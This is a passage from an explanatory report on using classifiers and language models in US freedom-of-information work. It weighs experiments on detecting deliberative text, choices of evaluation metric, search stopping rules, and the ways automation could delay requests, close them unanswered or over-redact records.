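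The researchers tried eight ways of prompting each model. In the simplest, they just asked whether the sentence would be deliberative under Exemption 5. In another, known as chain-of-thought prompting, they had the model write first whether the sentence concerned an undecided matter, then whether it expressed an opinion or recommendation instead of a fact, and finally its answer. In a third, they added five labelled examples from other batches of the papers, chosen because the simplest prompt had got them wrong. The small model did best with the steps and these hard examples combined. They also tried a vote, in which a second copy of the model saw the first one's answer and a third broke any tie.

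The table gives the main results, with false-positive rates calculated from the published figures. F2 combines precision and recall, as F1 does, but gives more weight to recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Branting and colleagues) | 0.620 | 0.720 | 21% | 0.697 |
| BERT (Branting and colleagues) | 0.730 | 0.710 | 13% | 0.714 |
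| Qwen, simplest prompt | 0.708 | 0.458 | 8% | 0.493 |
| Qwen, steps | 0.542 | 0.746 | 25% | 0.694 |
| Qwen, steps and hard examples | 0.542 | 0.800 | 27% | 0.731 |
| Qwen, vote | 0.769 | 0.400 | 5% | 0.442 |
| Gemini, simplest prompt | 0.554 | 0.808 | 26% | 0.740 |
| Gemini, steps and hard examples | 0.558 | 0.760 | 24% | 0.709 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.287 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.668 |

When its prompt included steps and hard examples, Qwen caught about 1,033 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences and missed 258. Only 54.2% of its flags were right, so it must have wrongly flagged about 873 of the 3,211 releasable sentences, or 27%. Gemini did about equally well with the simplest prompt. This is good news for agencies that have to keep documents on their own machines, because they can run Qwen locally.

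It is less clear that either model improves on BERT, which missed more deliberative sentences but wrongly flagged only about half as large a share of the releasable ones. The comparison is slightly inexact because Larooij and Graus count 540 more releasable sentences than Branting and colleagues do. BERT also had an advantage because its training data could include other sentences from the same documents as the test sentences. A FOIA office would not have this advantage when it receives a request about a new subject.

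The hardest batch of Kagan's papers is a fairer test of that situation. In that batch, Qwen found 75% of the deliberative sentences and BERT found 57%, at roughly the same precision. The main advance since 2023 may be that a language model handles unfamiliar papers better, because it does not have to be trained on one official's files.

### When exempt text is rare

Precision depends heavily on how much exempt text there is to find. The relation is:

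precision = (exempt share × recall) ÷ (exempt share × recall + releasable share × false-positive rate)

If exempt sentences become rarer, the program makes fewer correct flags, while the releasable sentences that it can wrongly flag become more numerous.

Suppose the 300 emails about the grain elevator inspections contain 3,000 sentences, of which 240 (8%) are deliberative and 2,760 are releasable. If Qwen's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would catch 192 of the deliberative sentences and wrongly flag about 750 of the releasable ones. Its precision would fall from 54% to about 20%, so about four out of five suggestions would be wrong. BERT's precision would be higher, at about 33%, but most of its suggestions would still be wrong.

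The 8% comes from the Clinton papers, where one batch of Kagan's files had 84 deliberative sentences out of 1,048. Branting and colleagues left that batch out of their experiments because the two classes were so unequal in size, and Larooij and Graus did the same. Exempt text is common in the remaining batches partly because of how the documents were chosen. From the 2,945 files returned by a search for Kagan's name, Baron and his co-authors picked 32 that had a reasonable amount of arguably privileged text. For most batches, Baron also skipped documents that seemed unlikely to contain any.

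It is hard to say what share is typical of real FOIA requests. A request for option papers might well reach 29%, while one for a whole mailbox could fall below 8%. The false-positive rate could also change, because much of the extra text in a mailbox would be routine, such as meeting times and newsletters. A model might seldom mistake such text for advice, but routine text can still be hard to classify. When Baron, Sayed and Oard added newspaper articles and other documents that a person would immediately recognise as outside the privilege, the best F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.67. Their classifiers processed each paragraph in isolation, with nothing to indicate that it came from a newspaper.

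An agency could measure how accurately a model identifies exempt text in the agency's own records fairly cheaply by running a blind test, which HHS's pilot lacked, on a random sample from several recent requests.

### Is a missed sentence worse than a wrong flag?

Larooij and Graus call Qwen's combination of steps and hard examples its best variant because they rank methods by recall and F2. The formula for F2 is:

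F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

For this variant it gives 0.731, against 0.714 for BERT. People usually describe F2 as giving recall twice the weight of precision, but it is easier to see what that means when the formula uses counts:

F2 = 5 × caught ÷ (5 × caught + 4 × missed + wrongly flagged)

In the F2 score, one missed sentence counts as much as four wrong flags, so crude methods can look good. A program that flagged every sentence would score about 0.67, higher than half of the 16 combinations of model and prompt that Larooij and Graus tested.

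The ranking almost reverses under the F0.5 score, which counts a wrong flag as four times as bad as a missed sentence. BERT gets 0.73, Qwen's vote 0.65, Qwen's simplest prompt 0.64 and the "best" variant 0.58.

Larooij and Graus argue that failing to redact sensitive information can do much more harm than suggesting too many redactions. This makes sense if the program only makes suggestions. A reviewer can reject a wrong flag in a few seconds but may not notice an exempt sentence the program missed, and nobody can take back a released record. Baron and colleagues observed in 2021 that FOIA reviewers put finding all the exempt text well ahead of avoiding unnecessary flags, and that this contributes to delay. They still used F1 to judge their classifiers, because a program that makes suggestions is only useful if it also avoids flagging much of the releasable text.

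The argument is weaker under FOIA, because the law presumes that records are open and courts read its exemptions narrowly. If an agency releases an informant's name, someone could be killed, and a weight of four to one would be far too low. If it releases a three-month-old opinion about a programme it has since cancelled, the only harm may be embarrassment, and the foreseeable-harm test may require release anyway. A single weight cannot suit both cases, and four to one looks too high for much of what the deliberative process privilege covers.

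It also matters whether reviewers actually reject the incorrect flags. The grain elevator example has about 750 of them, and rejecting them at ten seconds each would take about two hours. That is manageable for one request, but an office with thousands of requests would be tempted to go faster.

Software could remove some wrong flags before a person sees them, but it would also remove some correct ones. Larooij and Graus looked at cases in which a second model disagreed with the first and a third sided with the second. The second and third models removed 1,087 flags, of which 611 were wrong and 476 were right. That is a very bad tradeoff as measured by F2, but a judge applying the foreseeable-harm test might object less if the sentences were about old policy disputes.

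### What the labels leave out

The privilege depends on timing, which a sentence alone often does not show. The official's remark about ending the grain elevator inspections would get the same label whether it came before or after the cancellation.

The models' correct classifications also suggest that they respond mainly to wording. Larooij and Graus examined the sentences that all eight variants classified correctly. Of the deliberative ones, 85% contained words such as "I" or "we" and 75% contained verbs such as "could" or "should", compared with 35% and 17% of the releasable ones. The past tense, which might indicate that a decision had already been made, was nearly as common in the deliberative sentences (47%) as in the releasable ones (53%).

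The wording of some sentences suggests the wrong label. One deliberative sentence includes "Give all primary civil authority to HCFA" (the agency that then ran Medicare) but has none of the usual signs of opinion. Another sentence, which says a politician expects to know in two weeks whether there is agreement on a bill, has many of those signs but is labeled releasable.

More context would probably make models more accurate. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.57 when Baron and colleagues added the document's header to prompts that otherwise contained the same paragraph and instructions. A header can show the date, the sender and whether anyone outside the government received the message. But the MITRE labels were deliberately assigned without considering such context, so a model scored against them gets no credit for using it well.

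None of the labels test for foreseeable harm either. Baron and his co-authors set that test aside in 2021 because it depends on current events and agency policy. A model with a perfect score would therefore flag every piece of advice, including advice that the agency has to release. Some of Qwen's 1,033 "correct" flags might be over-redactions in a real case, which would put its true false-positive rate above 27%.

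The collection also covers only two White House officials in the 1990s, and nearly all the labels are based on Baron's reading of the law. An inspector's field notes or a procurement officer's emails may look quite different.

Both models in the 2026 test were much weaker than the strongest available by late 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about wording, and it could read a whole email thread before judging a sentence. It is hard to guess how much better it would do, and the test's labels may not show the improvement. Two experienced lawyers disagreed about 17% of the paragraphs they both marked, so beyond a certain point a higher score would mostly mean closer agreement with one of them.

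### Other exemptions

Researchers in Britain have built classifiers for two exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act: personal information, and information that could damage the country's interests abroad. Their collection has 3,801 government documents, of which 502 (13%) are sensitive on one or both grounds. They began with word counts. In *Using Part-of-Speech N-grams for Sensitive-Text Classification*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2015) added grammatical patterns, which are short sequences of word types such as nouns and verbs. Later versions added measures of word meaning. These classifiers judge whole documents, so they could help a reviewer decide what to read first but would not show which lines to redact. The documents are too sensitive to share, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

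The British group has also tested whether such software helps reviewers, which the Clinton experiments did not. According to Branting and colleagues, the 2020 user study found that reviewers became faster and more accurate with a classifier whose balanced accuracy was only 0.7. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of exempt items that the program flags and the share of releasable items that it leaves alone. BERT scored between 0.72 and 0.80 on the Clinton sentences, and Qwen's best variant works out at about 0.76. These scores are encouraging, but balanced accuracy does not depend on how much of the text is exempt. Where little is exempt, a program that scores 0.76 can still be wrong in four flags out of five, and reviewers may find it less helpful.

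The FOIA Assistant looks for personal information by using a ready-made program for names and patterns for phone and social security numbers. Branting and colleagues describe this part of the tool but do not measure its accuracy. The FOIA analysts they interviewed did not treat every address as private, and they left the domain visible when they redacted a personal email address.

A high accuracy score can mislead if the test documents contain the answer. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell sensitive from non-sensitive US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. A simple classifier was right 99% of the time on the raw text, but many cables still had classification marks in the body, such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph, which often gave away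 the answer. On a set of 16,000 cables without those marks, its accuracy was 86%, and BERT had the highest accuracy, at 89%.

Just over half of those 16,000 cables were sensitive. If only 2% were sensitive, roughly the share that the State Department kept secret from 1998, BERT's precision would fall from 92% to about 18%.

A FOIA classifier trained on past redactions could take a similar shortcut. Officials often put "draft" or "deliberative" at the top of a message, whether or not the privilege applies. If a classifier learns to rely on those words, any official could get a message flagged as exempt by typing one of them. An agency can check for this by removing such headings from the test documents and seeing how much accuracy drops.

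## How could automation delay a request or close it unanswered?

An agency can close a request without deciding whether the law protects the records. Federal agencies closed 1,635,055 requests in fiscal year 2025, 49.6% of them for procedural or administrative reasons, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The most common reason was that the agency found no records, which accounted for 29.7% of all closures, or about 486,000. Many of these closures must be correct, because people write to the wrong agency, send the same request twice or ask for records that don't exist. The figures don't show whether software played a part in any of them. But many requests depend on decisions that software could make before redaction begins.

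Agencies already use people or ordinary software to do most of the things in the table below, and requesters have documented abuse of some of these practices. The claim that an AI system has wrongly delayed or closed a FOIA request is still a hypothesis.

| Route | What the requester sees | What record it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow track | A longer wait | The track and date in the case system | Sorting documented; wrong sorting by software hypothetical |
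| Repeated clarification | Letters with short deadlines | The letters, and perhaps a closure marked "withdrawn" | Documented, with no sign of AI |
| Rejection as vague or improper | A closure letter, or an error on a web form | The request and the reason, if the system logs them first | Closures documented; wrong rejection by software hypothetical |
| Merger with a supposed duplicate | A closure letter, or records that answer someone else's request | The text of both requests | Linking documented; wrong merger by software hypothetical |
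| "Still interested" letter | A letter with a deadline, or nothing at all | The letter and the closure date | Documented, with no sign of AI |
| Needless referral | A notice that another office has the request | The dates on which it left and came back | Referral documented; needless referral by software hypothetical |
| Failed search | "No records", or a release that looks complete | Search terms, ranking and stopping point, if the agency keeps them | Missed records documented in other fields; hypothetical for AI in FOIA |

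### Before anyone searches

The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes a survey of 193 current and recent federal FOIA staff. When the committee asked how they keep difficult requests from delaying easy ones, staff most often mentioned sorting. Some offices hurry through what they call "super simples", while others take requests in the order they arrive.

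A classifier that sorts by wording could learn that "all" and "any" usually appear in very large requests. It might then send a request for "all four pages of the March inspection report" to the track for complex requests. The requester would have little reason to suspect a mistake, since long waits are normal on that track. The agency could find such mistakes fairly easily by comparing each request's track with the number of pages it actually involved.

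Letters asking for clarification are better documented. The National Security Archive (2026) reviewed its own requests for 2024 and 2025 and counted 26 cases in which an agency asked it to clarify or narrow a request. In 18 of them, the agency also threatened to close the request if the Archive missed the deadline. The Department of Energy, for example, found 92,823 pages that might answer a request for greenhouse gas reports. It gave the Archive three business days to narrow the request and would otherwise consider it "voluntarily withdrawn". The department cited a threshold of 5,000 pages, but this only affects fees and does not oblige anyone to narrow a request. Other agencies asked for document titles or the names of more custodians, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

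These cases come from one frequent requester with a stake in the matter, so they don't show how common the practice is. An official has to spend some time on a request before writing such a letter, but a program using a language model could send one automatically whenever a request scored below some threshold for clarity, and another if the reply also scored too low. The agency may stop the 20-day clock only once to ask for information, but it can still close the request if the requester misses one deadline to reply. If the agency records the closure as a withdrawal, it is counted among the 1.8% that look like the requester's own choice.

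Agencies closed about 131,000 requests in fiscal year 2025 as improper and another 20,000 as not reasonably described. Some of these hardly count as requests. One survey respondent had received a request that said only "hello", and wanted the government's FOIA.gov portal to filter out such submissions. A program could do that easily, but it would have more trouble with a clumsy request that staff could still answer, such as "papers on why you stopped checking the grain towers". An official at the safety agency would understand this immediately, whereas a program that looks for an office, a date range and a type of record would find none of them.

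*Privacy Act of 1974* (2025), a Department of Homeland Security rule in force since 22 January 2026, allows the department to close a request without first asking what the requester meant if the request does not adequately describe the records. If the department does ask, the requester has 30 working days to reply. The requester may file again after a closure, but the new request presumably goes to the back of the queue.

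The same rule requires nearly everyone to file through a website and generally ends requests by post, fax and email. It does not mention AI, but a filter on those websites would apply to almost every request the department receives. If the filter turned people away before the site assigned a case number, the department would have no request to count as late or denied.

### Duplicates, old requests and referrals

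Agencies closed about 53,000 requests as duplicates in fiscal year 2025. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS, has a case system that links similar requests so that staff can process them faster, according to HHS's latest FOIA report. Linking requests is sensible as long as they are for the same records.

Suppose a second reporter asks the safety agency for emails about the grain elevator inspections from January to June. The two requests are worded almost identically, so a program that merges requests by similarity might close the later one as a duplicate, although nobody has searched May and June. An auditor could check a sample of these closures quickly, because comparing the text of the two requests is usually enough to spot the mistake.

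Agencies also write to people with long-delayed requests to ask whether they are still interested. The National Archives' *“Still Interested” Letters Must Give 30 Working Days for Response* explains that an agency may close the request if it hears nothing in the time allowed. This is reasonable because staff shouldn't spend weeks on records that nobody wants any more. But the requester may have lost interest only because the agency took so long. MuckRock (2026) reports that agencies have been sending more of these letters and often close cases just days later.

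In fiscal year 2010, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) received 46,586 requests and closed 11,652 after "continued interest" calls and letters, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. CMS did not report how many of those requesters had failed to reply.

In August 2025 the Department of Energy announced in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that it would close every request made before 1 October 2024 unless the requester got in touch within 30 days. The notice covered 93 of the National Security Archive's requests, some more than ten years old. A requester who did not read the Federal Register might have had no warning.

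A federal court struck down the policy on 5 August 2026. According to American Oversight (2026), the watchdog group that won the case, the court held that FOIA does not let agencies impose extra conditions because they are late. American Oversight has since demanded that the US Agency for International Development drop a similar policy.

The Energy Department did this with a notice and didn't need AI. A case system could make it routine by sending a letter on the second anniversary of every request and closing the case 30 working days later, even if the letter had gone to a spam folder.

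Referral goes further than consultation because the other agency receives the records and responds to the requester about them itself. In fiscal year 2025, agencies closed about 14,000 requests because they had referred all the records. A program that looks for outside email addresses could easily refer or consult too often. In the reporter's case, it might send the Department of Agriculture every newsletter that one of its officials had received.

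Under Homeland Security's new rule, forwarding can use up time even within one department. If a requester asks for help finding the right office, the department's Privacy Office forwards the request and names the office it chose. That office then has the full response period to answer, and a requester who disagrees with the choice has to appeal.

### When a search stops too early

In the common form of predictive coding, the program ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and the reviewer starts at the top. The first hundred may nearly all be relevant, but relevant documents become rarer further down the list, and someone has to decide when to stop.

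Suppose the safety agency ranks the reporter's 2,500 emails in this way and tells the reviewer to stop after 50 irrelevant emails in a row. The program has learned mostly from emails that contain "grain elevator" or "inspection programme". After 600 emails, the reviewer has found 300 relevant ones, but the last 50 emails were irrelevant, so the review ends. The deputy director's "let's pull the plug before the hearing" is ranked 1,400th because it shares almost no words with the emails the program learned from. The reporter gets 300 emails and no hint that there are more. If the program had searched the wrong mailbox, or if the relevant records were scanned images without searchable text, the agency might have answered "no records".

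As at Customs, the agency can estimate how much the search missed by reading a random sample of the rejected emails. Say it reads 400 of the remaining 1,900 and finds eight relevant ones, or 2%. The rejected emails then probably include about 38 relevant ones, so the search found 300 out of roughly 338, a recall of 89%. Because the sample contained only eight relevant emails, this estimate is imprecise. The search could have missed anywhere from about 17 to 74, so recall could be as low as 80% or as high as 95%.

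A precise estimate of recall requires a large sample when relevant records are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives roughly 385 as the number of relevant documents a random sample needs to estimate recall to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence. If 13.5% of documents are relevant, as the estimate of 338 implies for the reporter's case, the sample would need about 2,850 documents, more than the 2,500 emails in the collection. If only 1% are relevant, it would need 38,500. Reading everything is simpler for a small request, but the sample may be well worth the effort in a collection of a million documents.

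*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) analyses a less laborious check called the target rule. Staff choose ten relevant documents at random, and the ranked review continues until it has found all ten. If the review had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that these included all ten would be 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. So once all ten have turned up, the review has very probably found more than 70% of the relevant documents. The paper calculates that ten documents are enough to guarantee just over 74% with 95% confidence, and that nine would be enough for 70%.

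Under the target rule, one marking error can greatly increase the amount of reading. If one of the ten documents was wrongly marked relevant, the program may rank it near the bottom, and the reviewer then has to read almost the whole collection to reach it.

Most stopping rules aim for a fixed recall, such as finding 70% of the relevant documents, partly because they originated in legal searches, as *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) explains. A search that stopped at 70% would miss about 100 of the reporter's 338 relevant emails, and the percentage doesn't show whether those are newsletters or the messages that explain why the agency cancelled the programme. The paper proposes stopping once there is enough evidence for the decision at hand. That may work for a medical question, but it would work badly for FOIA because an official would be deciding how much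 the reporter needs to know.

A language model that checks every document separately avoids the stopping problem but can still miss records. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined models that screened research papers for literature reviews and found that, in 46 of 54 cases, the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. These models are old by late 2026, and research papers are not government emails, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform in a FOIA office. It is still a good reason to measure a model's recall before relying on it. HHS is testing a language model that judges which records fall within a request, but its published results do not include recall.

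### Why a faster first pass may not shorten the wait

A basic result in the study of queues, Little's law, gives the average wait from two numbers that agencies publish:

average time in the system = requests pending ÷ requests completed per day

The average wait for a request is the number of requests pending divided by the number completed per day. This holds whatever order the office works in, but only when about as many requests arrive as leave. Homeland Security completed about a million requests in fiscal year 2025 and had 245,572 pending at the end of it, according to FedScoop. That is about 2,740 completed a day, which implies an average wait of about 90 days.

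The estimate is rough because the queue grew by about 24,500 over the year. It is also an average of waits that varied widely. The department reported an average of 20 days or less for its simple track. If half of its requests were simple and took 20 days, the other half would have to average 160 days to match the estimate.

Little's law fits consultations between agencies better, because the number pending rose only from 4,100 to 4,124. Agencies completed 8,013 consultations during the year, so each took about 188 days on average. If the safety agency waited for Agriculture's view on a few newsletters, the reporter could wait an extra six months.

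Closing requests unanswered also shortens the implied wait. If Homeland Security closed 50,000 old requests this way and otherwise kept working at the same pace, the implied wait would drop from 90 days to about 71, although staff would have answered no extra requests.

A faster first pass shortens the wait only if the office completes more requests as a result. If a program can propose redactions for ten requests a day but staff can check only four, the office still completes only four a day. The other requests wait for staff review instead of for the program.

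Checking a program's redactions can take much longer than producing them. In HHS's main test, the program took just over eight hours, but a person spending ten seconds on each of its 148,813 redactions would need about 413 hours, or ten working weeks, to check them. The ten seconds is an assumption, because HHS has not published checking times. A computer twice as fast would save only about four of the roughly 421 total hours.

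A reviewer may need less than ten seconds for the hundredth appearance of the same phone number, since they could approve all the copies at once, but would probably need more for a disputed piece of advice. Ten seconds also leaves no time to look for exempt text that the system missed. At this pace, checking takes just under two minutes a page, so the system would save staff time only if they needed longer than that to redact a page themselves.

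HHS may already have the data to settle this. Its privacy assessment for a web-based redaction suite lists redaction recommendations, reviewers' edits, final redactions and system logs among the information the suite handles. If the logs include times, HHS could work out how long each page waited for a reviewer and how long the reviewer spent on it.

An office can also remove the bottleneck by checking less. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that staff losses limit how carefully FOIA offices can check an AI's work when they are also under pressure to be efficient. Requesters would get answers sooner, but those answers would contain more of the AI's mistakes.

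### Could automation shorten the queue?

Automation could help where it saves people's time. The National Institutes of Health, part of HHS, has licensed software that follows a face through a video and blacks it out, and staff can review six videos at once. The Food and Drug Administration uses e-discovery software to learn early where the records are and how many there might be. HHS has also connected its pilot to the department's record systems, so FOIA staff can search them directly, presumably without waiting for another office to do it. Better searches could also find more records. David Cuillier, a member of the FOIA Advisory Committee, told CJR that AI is especially helpful for going beyond basic keywords.

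If Homeland Security completed 10% more requests, or about 100,000 more a year, and the number of new requests stayed the same, its queue would shrink by roughly 75,000 a year and disappear in a little over three years. But the department received 107,961 more requests in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before, and another rise of that size would cancel out the whole gain.

AI may be partly responsible for the growth in requests. In the FOIA Advisory Committee's survey, conducted from January to March 2026, 46% of respondents said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they had not and 50% didn't know. Of those who had received them, 58% thought they made up 10% or less of all requests, and 6% thought they made up more than half.

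Respondents were guessing at AI use, mostly from odd or formal language, repeated errors, the sender's reputation and requests that arrived seconds apart. The committee points out that ordinary programs have generated and sent request letters for years. CJR, for instance, describes automated campaigns by Metric Media, a right-wing network of news sites that has filed thousands of public records requests, and by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that sometimes sent several a minute. The survey can't show how much of the 14% rise in federal requests in fiscal year 2025 AI caused.

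Staff cuts can also stop requests, even when no software is involved. One respondent's agency had laid off the team that took in requests, and the respondent had not received a request since February 2025.

Britain's freedom-of-information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also heard from staff that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and unclear. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (22 October 2026) suggests that these requests may explain the increase in requests that many public authorities saw in 2025. AI-written requests cause delay because staff have to ask what the requester wants, correct false claims about the law and read long replies that may also come from a chatbot.

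But the ICO does not treat the use of AI to write a request as a reason to reject it. If the request meets the ordinary legal requirements, the authority must respond, even if it cites a court case that doesn't exist. When a request is unclear, staff should promptly ask for clarification. When a request would cost too much to answer, they should help the requester narrow it. Authorities may consider refusing requests that are excessively burdensome, substantially repeat earlier ones or serve only to disrupt their work.

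Some of the American respondents would have software detect and delete AI-generated requests. That would be a mistake if the software relied on the signs they listed. A person who asked a chatbot for help because they had never written to a government agency would likely also send a request with formal language and slightly wrong legal citations. If the agency deleted such requests without keeping copies, nobody could later count how many of these people it had turned away.

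## How could automation redact more than the law allows?

Agencies were over-redacting long before they used software to do it. FedScoop notes that a common criticism of FOIA is that agencies tend to redact too much. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the outlet that AI trained on past responses will reflect this tendency, and that automating redactions "almost guarantees" over-redaction at Homeland Security.

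Software could black out releasable text for at least five reasons, one of which is that it was trained on past responses. HHS and Customs have not published any measure of over-redaction, so it is unclear how much each reason matters in practice. The example passages below come from the invented grain elevator request.

### Learning from past redactions

A classifier learns to flag what earlier reviewers blacked out, which may be more than the law allowed. Suppose reviewers at the safety agency often blacked out cost figures in memos about ending a programme, although most of these figures were plain facts. The training data doesn't mark those redactions as mistakes, so the classifier will probably flag "The programme cost $2.1 million last year".

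It can even make the habit worse. Say the reviewers blacked out 70 of every 100 such figures and released the other 30, depending on who was on duty. If the classifier can't tell the 70 from the 30, it gives every cost figure a score of about 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5 it then flags all 100. (The same arithmetic would remove a bad habit that affected only 30 figures in 100, so training on past decisions sometimes helps.)

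Past decisions also go out of date. A classifier trained on releases from before 2016 would learn from reviewers who did not have to apply the foreseeable-harm test. In *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019) give the example of Brexit, where negotiations could make earlier remarks more sensitive. A classifier trained during such negotiations might keep flagging remarks that became harmless once the talks ended. McDonald and colleagues also warn that a classifier could wrongly associate an ethnic group with terrorism, leading departments to withhold too many documents about that group. They recommend checking live predictions for such skewed patterns.

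If the software keeps learning while people use it, each wrong flag that a reviewer accepts becomes another training example. The next version will be more likely to repeat the mistake.

Kunkler's "almost guarantees" may be too strong, because a general-purpose language model need not have learned from an agency's past responses. But the agency could bring the problem back by including old redactions as examples in the prompt, or by basing its written guidance on what reviewers have usually done.

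### Setting the cut-off to avoid leaks

When a program scores sentences, the right cut-off for suggesting a redaction depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a sentence is exempt, L the harm of releasing an exempt sentence and W the harm of withholding a releasable one. Redacting does less expected harm when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

which puts the cut-off at

p = W ÷ (W + L)

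If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a leak is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.2, and if a leak is 99 times as bad, it falls to 0.01. At 0.01, the program would black out "Inspectors visited eleven sites" even if it estimated only a 3% chance that the sentence was exempt.

An office may set one cautious cut-off for redacting everything, from informants' names to old policy advice. It has reason to, because the victim of a leak will complain, while a requester usually can't tell that a blacked-out sentence was harmless. The only specific check that HHS reports was for identifiers its system had missed. An office that judges its software only by such misses can improve the result by lowering the cut-off, which makes the software redact more.

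Errors from separate exemption checks also add up. Suppose a program runs five checks and each wrongly flags 5% of releasable sentences. If the mistakes are independent, the program will flag about 23% of releasable sentences at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). Real mistakes would overlap more, so the total would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

A language model that only answers yes or no has no cut-off to inspect, but an instruction such as "if in doubt, redact" can lead it to over-redact, much as a low cut-off would.

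### Judging a sentence without its context

A sentence alone often does not show whether a decision was still open, so the output of a model that follows the steps Larooij and Graus set out is sometimes a guess. For example, "I'd say the inspections cost too much for what they find" could be advice given before the cancellation or an explanation of it to staff after 14 March, which the privilege would not cover.

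Names raise a similar difficulty. "Ruth Hale approved the cancellation" should normally be releasable if Hale runs the agency, but there may be a privacy argument against releasing it if she is a junior clerk who processed the form. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis taught reviewers to consider a person's role in this way for an experiment described in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. A named director's salary is more likely to be publishable than an ordinary employee's.

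They also point out that a reviewer may have to check whether a fact is already public. "Inspections will stop on 30 June" might look like an internal plan even if the agency announced it in a press release, and a program can't detect that without access to the release.

The agency could fix much of this by giving the system the whole email thread, the date of the decision, a staff directory and the agency's past announcements. HHS claims that its system "considers context" and refers to the requirements of each case, but it does not specify what context the system receives.

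### Blacking out a paragraph for one clause

One of the emails the reporter requested might contain this paragraph: "The Ohio office inspected four elevators in January. Dust was above the legal limit at three. We have told the operators. I'd hold the report until after the hearing." Only the last sentence gives advice. If the software classifies whole paragraphs, it will also black out the finding that three elevators exceeded the legal dust limit.

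Software that redacts whole paragraphs can withhold more than the law allows even if it correctly identifies which paragraphs contain exempt text. Suppose 8% of sentences are exempt, scattered at random through paragraphs of five sentences each. The chance that a releasable sentence shares its paragraph with an exempt one is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, so an agency that redacted by paragraph would withhold about 28% of the releasable text. Exempt sentences tend to cluster, which would lower the figure.

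Even redacting a whole sentence can withhold too much. In "Since dust is over the limit at three elevators, I'd hold the report", the agency could release the first clause and withhold the second.

### One instruction for every case

Software built on a language model usually sends the model standing instructions along with every document. These may include a guidance file with the agency's own rules. A rule such as "Treat discussion of budgets as deliberative" could seem sensible to a lawyer who is thinking of arguments about next year's spending, but in the reporter's case it would also lead the model to black out the $2.1 million.

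Staff manuals contain bad instructions too, but some people will question or forget them. A change to the file affects every page the software processes from then on. A mistake that caused a wrongful redaction in a quarter of the 100,000 to 140,000 requests that Homeland Security planned to process with AI would affect 25,000 to 35,000 requesters. MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews* reports that HHS has merged its separate FOIA programmes into one under the Office of the Secretary. A mistaken instruction there could affect requests about drug approvals, disease outbreaks and Medicare on the same day.

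Instructions can also widen an exemption by omitting a legal requirement. The steps in Larooij and Graus's prompt do not include a check for foreseeable harm, which was reasonable in an experiment whose labels did not account for it. An agency that copied the prompt would skip that requirement in every case.

An agency can find mistakes of this kind fairly easily if it keeps dated copies of its instructions. It can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred pages and have someone read the passages where the results differ.

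### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

In response to such worries, HHS says its analysts review and approve every suggestion. Customs employees are also supposed to review what Google's tool recommends. But a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, whom Dent quotes from the Washington Post, expects AI redaction to be "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told FedScoop that AI might help find documents but is not ready for redactions, which are "a legal question with significant nuance (and debate)".

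Human approval answers Venzke's objection if reviewers make the legal judgement themselves, but much less well if they mostly accept the redactions already marked on the page. Three small experiments give some idea of which is more likely.

McDonald and colleagues recruited eight people with a background in politics or international relations who knew the British Freedom of Information Act. After an hour's training, each reviewed 60 real government documents for personal information and for information that could damage international relations. They reviewed 20 of the documents without suggestions. For the other 40, a simulated classifier labelled each document as sensitive or not. It got five labels wrong in one set of 20 and none in the other. A government expert had judged five documents in each of the three sets to be sensitive.

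| Average for the eight reviewers | No suggestions | Imperfect classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents they identified | 32.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Releasable documents they wrongly judged sensitive | 31.7% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Words reviewed per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

With the imperfect classifier, people worked much faster and wrongly withheld fewer documents, but they did no better than the classifier would have done alone. It identified 60% of the sensitive documents and wrongly flagged 20% of the releasable ones. McDonald and colleagues do not report how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, so people may have deferred to the classifier, or they may have corrected some of its mistakes and made new ones.

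The results with the perfect classifier point towards a mixture. None of the eight reviewers agreed with it every time. Together they got 27 of their 120 judgements on releasable documents wrong, although the classifier had correctly labelled all of those documents as not sensitive. So these reviewers did not simply defer to the software, and they withheld too much even when its labels favoured release.

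Trained FOIA officers might behave differently. Without suggestions, the eight reviewers' balanced accuracy was 0.5, no better than chance, so they had a lot to gain from help and little expertise to question it. They also saw a different set of 20 documents at each level of help, so some of the improvement may be due to some sets being easier.

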